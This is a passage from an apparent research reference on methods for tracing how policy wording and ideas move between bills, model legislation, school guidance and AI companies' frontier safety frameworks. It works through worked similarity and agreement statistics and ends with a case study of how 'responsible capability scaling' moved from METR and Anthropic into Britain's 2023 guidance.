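The best-known use of local alignment on legislation concerns the Affordable Care Act. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) collected every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10 and split them into 119,704 sections, which gave about 7.2 billion possible pairs. To save computing time, they discarded very common ten-word sequences and aligned only the roughly 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five of the remaining sequences.

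They compared characters instead of words. Each matching character added 2 points and each mismatch subtracted 1. Opening a gap subtracted 5 points, and each character in it subtracted another 0.5, so one long insertion lowered the score less than several short ones of the same total length. This suits legislation, because someone who adapts a borrowed clause often adds a whole phrase at once.

One of the matches concerned a duty on employers to give nursing mothers time to express milk. The law's wording closely follows a Senate bill from June 2009 that never left committee. The matching passage makes up only 59% of the bill's section and 55% of the law's, so a comparison of whole sections could easily have missed it. In an important change, the law required employers to provide a private place, while the bill had required only reasonable efforts to do so.

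Bills contain a lot of *boilerplate*, such as standard sections that set up commissions or require reports, and it produces many matches unrelated to borrowed policy. Wilkerson and colleagues read 3,400 of their stronger matches and found a shared policy idea in only about 16%. They defined a policy idea as a specific grant of legal authority, such as a power or a duty. They used their labels to train a program to recognise boilerplate and to choose a cutoff score of 1,046 for matches that weren't boilerplate.

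In tests, this procedure caught 97.3% of the shared ideas (its *recall*), but only 65% of the matches it flagged were real (its *precision*). Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the program failed to recognise, so the researchers labelled another 2,000 matches by hand to improve it.

The recall figure is less impressive than it looks because the test covered only passages that already shared a good deal of text. An idea that a drafter had reworded completely could not count as a miss. The cutoff also excludes short passages. At 2 points per character, even a perfect match needs 523 characters, or roughly 85 words, to reach it. A 30-word definition copied exactly from an AI company's framework would fall far short.

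Linder and colleagues dealt with boilerplate without labelling anything by hand. They compared the vocabulary of each match with that of 1,000 other matches picked at random, and reduced its score according to how ordinary it was:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the 1,000 other matches)

Similarity here runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). In a hypothetical example, a match that scores 100 would keep 90 points if its average similarity to the others were 0.1, but only 40 if it were 0.6.

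Linder and colleagues applied local alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. The median score was 18, while a New Jersey bill and a North Carolina bill with nearly the same long passage on tax credits for renewable energy scored 388. They tested the scores against lists of related bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Pairs that scored above 100 were usually on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored much lower, partly because legislators can write bills on the same topic independently. On a combined measure of precision and recall, local alignment scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary. Random guessing would have scored 0.06.

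Dates can suggest which document came first, and Obamacare was an unusually convenient case. The Senate took a six-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel, replaced its text with a health reform, and held its final vote on 24 December 2009. The House then accepted the Senate's text unchanged. Wilkerson and colleagues counted only bills introduced before the Senate vote. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law.

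Most laws are harder to trace because their drafts are public for months or years before they pass, and other legislators can copy from them. Comparisons should therefore use the date of the first version containing the passage, not the date the law passed. Even then, Wilkerson and colleagues accept that text reuse cannot establish cause, and they relied on other evidence for particular claims of influence. For the clause on nursing mothers, they used a statement by the congresswoman who had sponsored an identical House bill, who said the law included a provision from her bill.

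### Model bills on AI

A *model bill* is a template for legislators to adapt. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that Workday, which sells human resources software, had promoted its own AI proposal in one state after another. Reporters had obtained the text and found parts of it in several state bills. According to the article, Amazon had earlier helped write data privacy legislation that became a model for several states.

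The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University later carried out a much broader search. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,804 bills about AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 from Congress and the rest from the states and Washington, D.C. The researchers split the bills into sentences, dropped any shorter than ten words, and compared the remaining sentences with three model bills.

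Their measure is a relative of edit distance that counts only insertions and deletions of characters:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) ÷ (total characters in both texts)

They used the "partial" version, which compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences reached 80%. For two sentences of 100 characters each, 80% allows 40 insertions and deletions, enough to replace about 20 characters, so changing "shall" to "may" would keep the score well above 80%.

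| Model bill | When it became public | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workday's proposal | March 2024, through The Record | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, from the American Legislative Exchange Council | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

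At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, closely matched one of the three templates. Outside groups may still have had considerable influence on the others. The researchers tested only three templates, and about 30% of the bills mainly set up task forces, for which a template on discrimination or civil rights would be little use.

The clearest match was between the Lawyers' Committee's model and the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2024. The sentences correspond almost one to one and in the same order, except that the bill omits the model's whole title on data security. In policy transfer terms, this is copying with one large omission. The bill fairly clearly borrowed from the model, since the Lawyers' Committee had published the model nine months earlier and endorsed the bill. The ACLU also endorsed the bill, so it was not neutral in this case.

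For Workday, the results were close to those of The Record, which had found similarities in six state bills. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these but not Connecticut's SB 2, which fell below their cutoff, and they added Oklahoma's HB 3835. Some disagreement is almost inevitable with a fixed cutoff, because a bill with nine matching sentences counts the same as a bill with none. The researchers also shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping on average 23% of the text, mainly the parts around words such as "artificial intelligence". They would have missed any borrowed sentences in the text they cut.

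The dates make it hard to tell who borrowed from whom. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's proposal, which became public only in 2024. Pham and colleagues suggest that Workday may have shared the text privately with legislators, or that some of the bills may have influenced Workday's drafting. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, and four of the bills that match it date from that year, so the same question arises. In both cases, the bills and the proposal could also have drawn on an older text. The researchers used the latest version of each bill, so a bill introduced early in 2023 might contain wording added later.

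Groups that write model bills look at existing ones. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, links to bills from California, Texas and Maine. If its text matched one of those bills, the match would probably not mean that the legislature had copied the model.

The number of bills similar to Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues think press coverage and opposition from campaigners may have contributed. That is plausible, but the figures for 2025 cover less than four months. Publicity would also give a sponsor a reason to rewrite borrowed sentences, which would lower the count even if the company's influence stayed the same.

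### State guidance on AI in schools

Guidance for schools is a useful comparison because it usually has no legal force and its writers are free to choose their own words. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages in all. Twenty-eight of the documents (78%) cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes template guidance, but far fewer appear to reproduce its wording. Wyoming's guidance uses the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

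The researchers counted 6,239 ten-word phrases shared between documents. They also used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, to find 88 nearly identical sentences. Because the ten-word phrases overlap, their count is higher than the number of copied passages. A single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

The counts also don't show which document borrowed from which. West Virginia's and Utah's guidance would resemble each other even if neither state had read the other's, because both adapted TeachAI's template. A researcher who did not have the template might well conclude that one state had copied from the other. Quotations from federal law could mislead in a similar way, since 29 of the documents cite the main student privacy law.

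Citations can help show who borrowed from whom. Memon and colleagues found 61 cases in which one state cited another, most often one of a few early publishers, including Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. Only eight were explicit adoptions, such as material that Wisconsin describes as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 were footnotes, reference-list entries or suggestions for further reading. The lead researcher had helped write Washington's guidance, though this hardly affects a count of citations.

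Memon and colleagues also used Jaccard similarity to compare the documents' sources. For an average pair of states, 13% of the sources that either state cited appeared in both documents. States in the same region were no more alike than states far apart, whereas DellaVigna and Kim found that proximity was the best predictor of how state policies spread before 2000. The states seem to have drawn on the same few national organisations and federal laws more than on their neighbours. But a list of sources does not show how drafters used them, so this is weaker evidence than matching text.

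### Searching for wording from frontier safety frameworks

None of these four studies compares AI companies' frontier safety frameworks with laws, but their methods would work for this with some changes. A dozen frameworks and a dozen policy texts make only 144 pairs, so a researcher could set a low cutoff and read every match. A low cutoff would catch short borrowed definitions that the cutoff used for Obamacare would have excluded.

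Boilerplate would be harder to handle in such a small collection. Almost every document about dangerous AI will contain phrases such as "catastrophic risk", and a few dozen texts are not enough to show which longer phrases are routine. One solution would be to compare the matches with a large set of unrelated laws and corporate policies. If a phrase about protecting whistleblowers is common in Californian statutes, for example, finding it in both SB 53 and a company's framework would be weak evidence that the legislature borrowed from the company.

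The collection would also need early and intermediate versions of each text, since companies revise their frameworks and bills change between introduction and passage. Comparing only current versions could make borrowing appear to run in the wrong direction, or hide it if a company has since deleted the passage. The collection should also include METR's original proposal and example drafts as a possible common source.

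A careful search might still find very few matches. Even the developers' own biological thresholds share hardly any wording, and legislators have good reasons to rewrite company language, which is often too vague for a statute. Finding no matches would be evidence against copying, but it would not rule out emulation.

Matching words works best between documents in the same language and of the same type, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It fails completely between an English framework and a Chinese or Korean law. Pham and colleagues had to leave out Puerto Rico's more than 20 AI bills because they were in Spanish. Translating everything into English first only partly solves the problem, because two translators can word the same sentence quite differently, and the long shared phrases that the method depends on are then lost. Numbers usually stay the same in translation, so it is easy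 to see when a Korean decree and an American law set the same compute threshold. However, two governments could easily choose the same round number independently.

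## Comparing concepts when the wording or the language differs

When drafters write in another language or reword every sentence, researchers have to compare ideas instead of wording. In *concept mapping*, they break a concept into parts and record which parts each document keeps, drops or adds. They can do this by hand, and software can help by finding passages with similar meanings or measuring which terms appear near each other.

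### Coding by hand

To code documents by hand, a researcher first writes a *codebook*, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. Coders then read every document and assign its passages to the categories. They can work in the original language, so a duty to test a model can receive the same code whether it is written in Korean or English.

How similar the documents look depends heavily on the categories used to code them. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded the goals, approaches and principles of 74 national AI strategies. Seventy-one support AI research and 68 support ethical use of AI, but the strategies differ much more on human rights and public participation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", meaning that governments adopt similar general language but choose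 different ways to act on it. Coding only the general goals would show broad agreement, so the categories have to be specific enough to show what a government would do.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the closest published codebook to what is needed for frontier safety frameworks. It traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of the companies' own documents. Six of the codebook's nine categories concern evidence about risk: what the developer tests, what level counts as crossing a threshold, how it tests, whether outsiders take part, what it publishes, and what a given result obliges it to do. Zhu also ranks "must" above "intend to", and "intend to" above "may", and treats a list that begins with "including" as defining the scope of a commitment but one that begins with "for example" as only illustrating it.

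Researchers can use these rules to find losses that a comparison of wording would barely show. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research as "substantially accelerating" progress, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version kept the phrase but compared progress only with "historical rates", dropping the only number. In announcing that version, the company said it had sharpened its capability levels. A law without a number might therefore look diluted compared with the older DeepMind text but faithful to the newer one. Overall, 75% of the material changes that Zhu found in existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

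Two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each contains a duty to test. Both find the duty in 90 passages, and neither finds it in three. They disagree about the other seven, with only the first coder finding the duty in four of them and only the second finding it in three. The first coder therefore says yes 94 times and the second 93 times, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.88. Although the coders agree on 93% of the passages, kappa is only (0.93 − 0.88) ÷ (1 − 0.88), or 0.42.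 If about half of the passages had contained the duty, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86.

In one of Zhu's checks on whether changes were material, two rounds of coding agreed 93% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43. Nearly all the changes in that sample were material, so the two rounds would have agreed on most of them by chance. Both figures are therefore worth reporting.

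*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) follows a common convention that treats a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement and anything higher as almost perfect. Agreement on difficult legal judgements is often lower than that. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities' rules on generative AI, two people classified 75 cases. They agreed on 88% of the codes for disclosure (kappa 0.82) but on only 57% of the overall classifications (kappa 0.40). Twenty-one of their 32 disagreements were at two boundaries, including whether a rule clearly prohibited something or only potentially did. Coders of AI policies will probably have similar trouble. They should agree fairly easily on whether a document mentions halting development, but much less easily on whether a heavily qualified promise to halt still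 counts as one.

Two coders can agree closely and still be wrong, since they may share a mistranslation or a misleading rule. In Zhu's study, every coder except Zhu was a language model using Zhu's codebook, so their agreement mainly shows that the codebook gives consistent results.

### Sentence embeddings across languages

Hand coding is slow, and a computer can narrow down what people need to read. The embeddings that picked out nearly identical sentences in American school guidance can also work across languages. Developers typically train multilingual models on translated sentence pairs, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists of numbers whatever their language. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, **a** and **b**, is the cosine of the angle between them:

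cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a Chinese sentence has the list (0.8, 0.6) and an English one has (0.6, 0.8). Both lengths are 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. An unrelated sentence with the list (−0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0 to the Chinese one.

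A researcher could use embeddings to rank every sentence in a Chinese policy by its similarity to Anthropic's biological threshold, then read the top twenty. The scores are weak evidence of borrowing. Embeddings capture a sentence's topic better than its legal effect, so "the developer must stop" and "the developer may continue" can score as similar. Two sentences about AI and biological weapons will usually resemble each other whether or not anyone borrowed. Scores can also run higher for some pairs of languages than for others. To check how reliable the scores are, the researcher could first score official translations and unrelated sentences on the same topic, and see how clearly the scores separate the two groups.

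Embeddings can also sort a collection into themes. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) used a program called BERTopic on 13 documents from the EU, the United Nations and other international bodies in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*. BERTopic groups passages with similar embeddings and lists each group's typical words. Two experts then named the groups, and a legal researcher separately coded six of the documents by hand. Together, this work produced 157 concepts. The method is good for finding out what a large collection covers, but themes are too broad to show whether a document ties a safeguard to a threshold.

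### Semantic networks and the meaning of "safety"

A *semantic network* links terms that often appear near each other. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) built one network for each of the European Union, the United States and China, using their official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. They counted how often two terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases). They kept links that were stronger than chance would predict, along with some for essential terms such as "safety".

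Their measure of strength is *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if the two terms only appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and −1 if they never appear together.

In the American texts, "safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both together in 14. Guo and Zhang do not give the total number of windows, but their other figures imply about 2,012. The calculation is then:

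- P(safety) = 280 ÷ 2,012 = 0.139
- P(robustness) = 15 ÷ 2,012 = 0.0075
- P(both) = 14 ÷ 2,012 = 0.0070

The two terms appear together about 6.7 times as often as they would by chance. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is 2.75, and −log₂ P(both) is 7.17, so NPMI = 2.75 ÷ 7.17 = 0.38.

| Texts | Term closest to "safety" | NPMI | Windows with the term | Of these, windows with "safety" | Implied total windows |
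| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 | about 7,400 |
| US | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 | about 2,000 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 | about 6,200 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China govern different things under the same name. In their view, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments alone cannot align such rules.

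The American result is too fragile to support this. "Robustness" and "reliability", the closest and second-closest terms to "safety", each seem to appear only once in the American texts, because each falls inside 15 windows of 15 tokens, the number a single occurrence produces. One sentence that mentioned both words near "safety" would be enough to produce the finding. If "robustness" had appeared once more, far from "safety", its score would have dropped to about 0.24. "Harm" has much better support, since it appears in 657 windows, but it scores only 0.18.

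The windows also seem to cover more text than Guo and Zhang intended. They chose 15 tokens to match the length of a complex policy clause. But the EU's AI Act alone runs to tens of thousands of words, so moving the window one word at a time would produce far more than 7,400 windows. They probably moved it along a reduced list of key terms, in which case 15 tokens could span several sentences.

The Chinese score has a different problem, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security and appears in 2,294 of the roughly 6,200 windows. A term that common cannot score highly with a rare one, even if the rare one never appears without it. "Rights and interests", for example, appears in 75 windows, always with *anquan*, but scores 0.225. "Stability" scores higher, at 0.242, although seven of its 135 windows do not contain *anquan*. A fairer comparison would combine "safety" and "security"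 in the English texts too.

The European result is the most solid. The AI Act borrows a good deal from EU product law, where "health" and "safety" are a standard pair, so this part of Guo and Zhang's interpretation is plausible. But the European texts also mention general-purpose AI 216 times and systemic risk 132 times. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and these are closer to the developers' frameworks than to product certification.

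Even better counts would not support the conclusion, because two governments could require the same test of the same model, one to protect health and the other to protect social stability. Finding out whether they govern the same thing would require comparing which models their rules cover, what developers must do, and what happens if they don't. The study is still a good reason not to assume that two governments mean the same thing by "safety".

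### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares duties directly across the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. None of the twenty hosts a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. The researchers coded 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They also recorded 205 cases where a full search found nothing, so readers can distinguish a government without a rule from one that nobody checked.

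The comparison covered provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and monitoring for breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of these areas, or fifteen if subnational rules are excluded. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

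The agreement is weaker still in what the provisions require. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 allow self-assessment and only six are in binding law. Most name a type of test without specifying what result would count as failing. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold.

Four jurisdictions take different approaches to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales limits self-replication and requires a way to shut systems down immediately. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. The EU's Code of Practice includes a commitment not to proceed. A coder who recorded only the risk would count all four as the same, although they share no trigger.

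Many of the differences come from existing domestic institutions. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they began working on AI. India, for example, added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its computer emergency team within six hours. This is close to what Acharya calls grafting.

The mapping has important limits. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU covers them best. Nobody on the team could code Korean, German, Arabic or Hebrew text unaided, so they used AI translations, which they checked by translating the text back and consulting experts. They generally made one record for each section of a document, so minor and major sections count equally toward the 22%. The study also excludes the United States, China and most voluntary company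 commitments, so it cannot show whether any of the twenty borrowed from a frontier safety framework.

### A grid for capability thresholds

Comparing a law with a framework requires categories narrower than "evaluation". The grid below splits a capability threshold into seven parts. The second column describes Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.4 of its policy. The third describes a hypothetical law whose drafters cited that policy in their consultation papers.

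| Part | Anthropic's lower threshold | Invented law | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | Help with making or obtaining, and then using, chemical or biological weapons | Help with biological weapons | Altered: narrower |
| Trigger level | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Each developer must publish a "capability threshold" of its own | Unclear |
| Test | Dangerous-capability evaluations, with no fixed pass mark | Evaluations before release, by a method the developer chooses | Kept |
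| Tied safeguard | The ASL-3 package of classifiers, access rules and security | "Appropriate measures" once a model reaches the threshold | Altered: weaker |
| Halt condition | None for this threshold | An existing product-safety regulator can suspend sales | Added |
| Who sets the level | Anthropic | The developer | Kept |
| Who checks | Anthropic, with outside review of its Risk Reports in certain cases | The product-safety regulator | Replaced |

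Coders give each part one of five codes: kept, altered, dropped, added or replaced. They mark a cell "unclear" if they have yet to settle it. A part counts as dropped only if it is missing from both the main document and everything published alongside it. For example, Zhu found that some of Anthropic's security commitments had moved from its main policy to a separate compliance document.

Legal strength needs two more entries, one for whether the verb is mandatory and one for whether the document is legally binding. A single entry would make a firmly worded guideline look like a statute. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions that use mandatory language such as "must", most of them in documents that are not binding law.

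Two people should fill in the grid separately before discussing their answers, ideally working from the documents in their original languages. A dozen documents give 84 cells, enough for a rough overall kappa but too few to calculate one for each part. In one of Zhu's checks, the alpha for 33 cases was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.82, a range from poor to good agreement. With so few cells, a list of the disagreements is more informative.

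### From the grid to a degree of transfer

The next table converts a completed grid into one of six results. It is this reference's proposal, and nobody has tested it yet. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) points out that every framework for analysing policy involves value choices about what to measure and how to weigh it, and that users should be able to see those choices. The main choice here is to treat a trigger level, a test, and a response (a safeguard or a halt) as the core of a capability threshold, because governments are unlikely to reach that combination independently.

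| Result | Wording kept | Parts kept | Domestic parts added | Evidence of borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Most of it, or a close translation | All or nearly all | None that change how the threshold works | A long match may be enough |
| Emulation | Little | The core and most other parts | Only details | A route from the source to the drafters |
| Hybridization | Any amount | Some working parts, often including the core | At least one that changes how the threshold works | A route from the source, and an origin for the added part |
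| Inspiration | None | None, or only the named capability | Most or all | Drafters' papers or recollections |
| Label transfer | The term itself | The core is missing | Any number | A route, or a term too unusual to be a coincidence |
| Independent convergence | Only common terms | Any number may match | The matching parts come from domestic practice or a shared problem | A search finds no route, and another origin explains the match |

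The last column is the best place to start, because concepts can have matching parts through either emulation or independent convergence. If there is neither a transfer route nor a convincing domestic origin, the result is unresolved.

A domestic part counts as an addition only if it changes how the threshold works. For example, a regulator's power to suspend sales counts because it adds a consequence that the source does not have. If naming a public body to receive documents were enough, nearly every borrowed law would be a hybrid, since almost every law names one.

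The table applies to one concept at a time, and a concept's source can be a law. Zhu reports that Anthropic promises in its compliance document to publish justifications within thirty days of a material update, in almost the same words as California's statute, so the text for that duty is close to a copy.

The invented law is a borderline case. Its drafters cited Anthropic's policy, so there is a route for transfer. They kept almost none of its wording except "capability threshold", but they did keep the test and a weaker form of the safeguard. They also gave a domestic regulator a power that changes how the threshold works. The classification depends on the trigger level, which the law requires developers to publish but does not set. The law is a hybrid if requiring developers to choose a level preserves the core of the concept, and label transfer if the law has to state the level itself.

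Either answer is defensible. A published level gives the regulator something to hold the developer to, but a developer could choose one so high or so vague that no model would ever reach it. A workable rule is to count the trigger as kept if the law requires a level specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a model has reached it. The invented law has no such requirement, so it is a borderline case of label transfer. If the regulator later issued guidance requiring specific levels, the law would become a hybrid without any change to its text.

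## Britain's 2023 guidance and the Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, describes what AI companies could include in their safety policies. It begins with a practice called "responsible capability scaling". The government may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, which had published its Responsible Scaling Policy five weeks earlier. However, a British minister was already using the government's own term for it in September, and the group that had developed the idea was advising both the government and Anthropic.

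### Before the Bletchley summit

Britain opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies on 4 September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. One of the summit's five objectives was to identify safety measures that individual companies should take. Ministers listed the objectives on 19 September in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), where they also named seven advisers to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. One adviser was Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

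Anthropic released the first version of its policy on the same day. In it, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its advice and described the commitments as in the spirit of both the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and said it hoped policymakers would find "useful inspiration" in the document.

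About a week later, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that the summit should lead to an agreement on "something that we call responsible capability scaling". The Independent's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit* quotes her comparing it to a smoke alarm. Companies would look for risks and know in advance at what level they would respond, and how. METR then published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) on 26 September. A footnote in the version METR revised a month later refers readers to a speech and tweets by Donelan about responsible scaling.

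In September, Donelan also asked leading companies to publish their policies in nine areas of safety, with responsible capability scaling first on the list. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), the company replied in a letter of 5 October. The government therefore had Anthropic's summary of its policy three weeks before the guide came out.

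The companies' answers appeared on the same day as the guide. The UK government's page collecting them lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, counts six, omitting Inflection. It also describes responsible capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action". That description was generous, since only Anthropic had published a full policy of this kind. When OpenAI (2023) wrote its update for the summit, it was still developing its Preparedness Framework, which it published in December. Google DeepMind's framework followed in May 2024.

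It is hard to tell whether the government influenced Anthropic's policy or the reverse. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response on that area, Anthropic welcomes the government's support for the idea and says it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It then writes, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own view. Anthropic was also replying to a minister, which gave it a reason to share the credit.

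At the end of the guide, the government thanks nine organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The nine include the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The government also showed the guide to the companies before publication, but does not record what any of them changed. None of the guide's seven footnotes cites Anthropic or METR. The closest is a reference to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and others, which supports a point about training data.

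METR's ideas could therefore have reached the drafters, who also had access to Anthropic's policy. What they took from either has to be judged from the text.

### Responsible capability scaling, part by part

The five components of METR's proposal are limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Five of the seven practices the government recommends correspond to these components: setting risk thresholds, committing to safeguards at each threshold, assessing risks, preparing to pause, and arranging internal governance with outside verification. The other two are adapting safeguards to each stage of deployment, and sharing information with governments and other companies.

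The table compares the three documents on the seven parts of a capability threshold.

| Part | METR's proposal | Anthropic's version 1.0 | British guide | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | Biological weapons and autonomous replication, as examples | Catastrophic misuse and autonomous replication | Cyberattacks and fraud, as examples; a longer list for testing | Altered: broader |
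| Trigger level | Specific observations that would make it unsafe to continue | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines and textbooks, or 50% success on set autonomy tasks | "Risk thresholds" that each company defines through testable observations | Kept |
| Test | Procedures to catch early warning signs | Evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Assessments before, during and after training, at no fixed interval | Kept |
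| Tied safeguard | Security before building a model, restrictions on use before release | A set of measures for each safety level | Specific measures for each threshold, then a check on the remaining risk | Kept |
| Halt condition | Readiness to pause | A commitment to pause | Preparations to pause | Altered: weaker than Anthropic's |
| Who sets the level | The developer | Anthropic | The company, in consultation with outsiders, including governments | Kept |
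| Who checks | The developer, with scope for outside verification | Anthropic's board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and a designated officer | The company and outside auditors, with updates to governments | Altered: governments added |

The main change is a shift in focus from capability to risk. Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The government asks companies how much risk they will accept, and gives the example of avoiding a release that significantly increases cyberattacks or fraud. It still links these thresholds to dangerous capabilities, and wants them precise enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. The trigger therefore counts as kept, even though the government lets companies set every level.

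Very little of the wording matches, but a few distinctive details do. Anthropic was worried about "overshooting" a threshold between tests, so it set its evaluations to trigger at lower capability levels than those that concerned it. It called the gap a buffer and set it at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in technique. The government also warns about "overshooting" and recommends "intentionally lower buffer thresholds". It warns that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its containment measures. It also suggests testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a phrase that ARC Evals used for its own research and shortened to ARA.

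The buffer is the detail least likely to have been developed twice independently. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, issued three days after the British guide, asks developers for testing, security and public reporting, but not for thresholds with responses fixed in advance. A shared problem can explain why both texts include the first three measures, but it explains the British guide's thresholds and fixed responses less well.

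The government adds a suggestion that companies might accept a risk only once they have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British health and safety law. Acharya would call this addition grafting. It barely changes how the threshold works, because the government presents it as an example of a criterion companies may use.

Britain's 2023 guidance has very little legal force. It describes practices with firm verbs such as "define" and "conduct", but the government states at the beginning that it is not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" of them.

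Responsible capability scaling is therefore a case of *emulation*, because the government kept the trigger, the test, the response and most of the other parts but wrote its own details. The guide as a whole is closer to a hybrid. Six of its nine areas come from voluntary commitments that leading companies made at the White House in July 2023, and the government added two of the others, on misuse and training data.

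The strongest rival explanation is that METR, Anthropic and British officials developed the idea together over the summer, so the texts overlap because of joint work and there was no finished original to borrow. Anthropic's credit to government proposals and Christiano's position on the advisory board both fit this account. British drafts from before 19 September would help settle the question, particularly if they already contained the buffer.

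### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at the summit on 21 May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, as well as the leading American developers.

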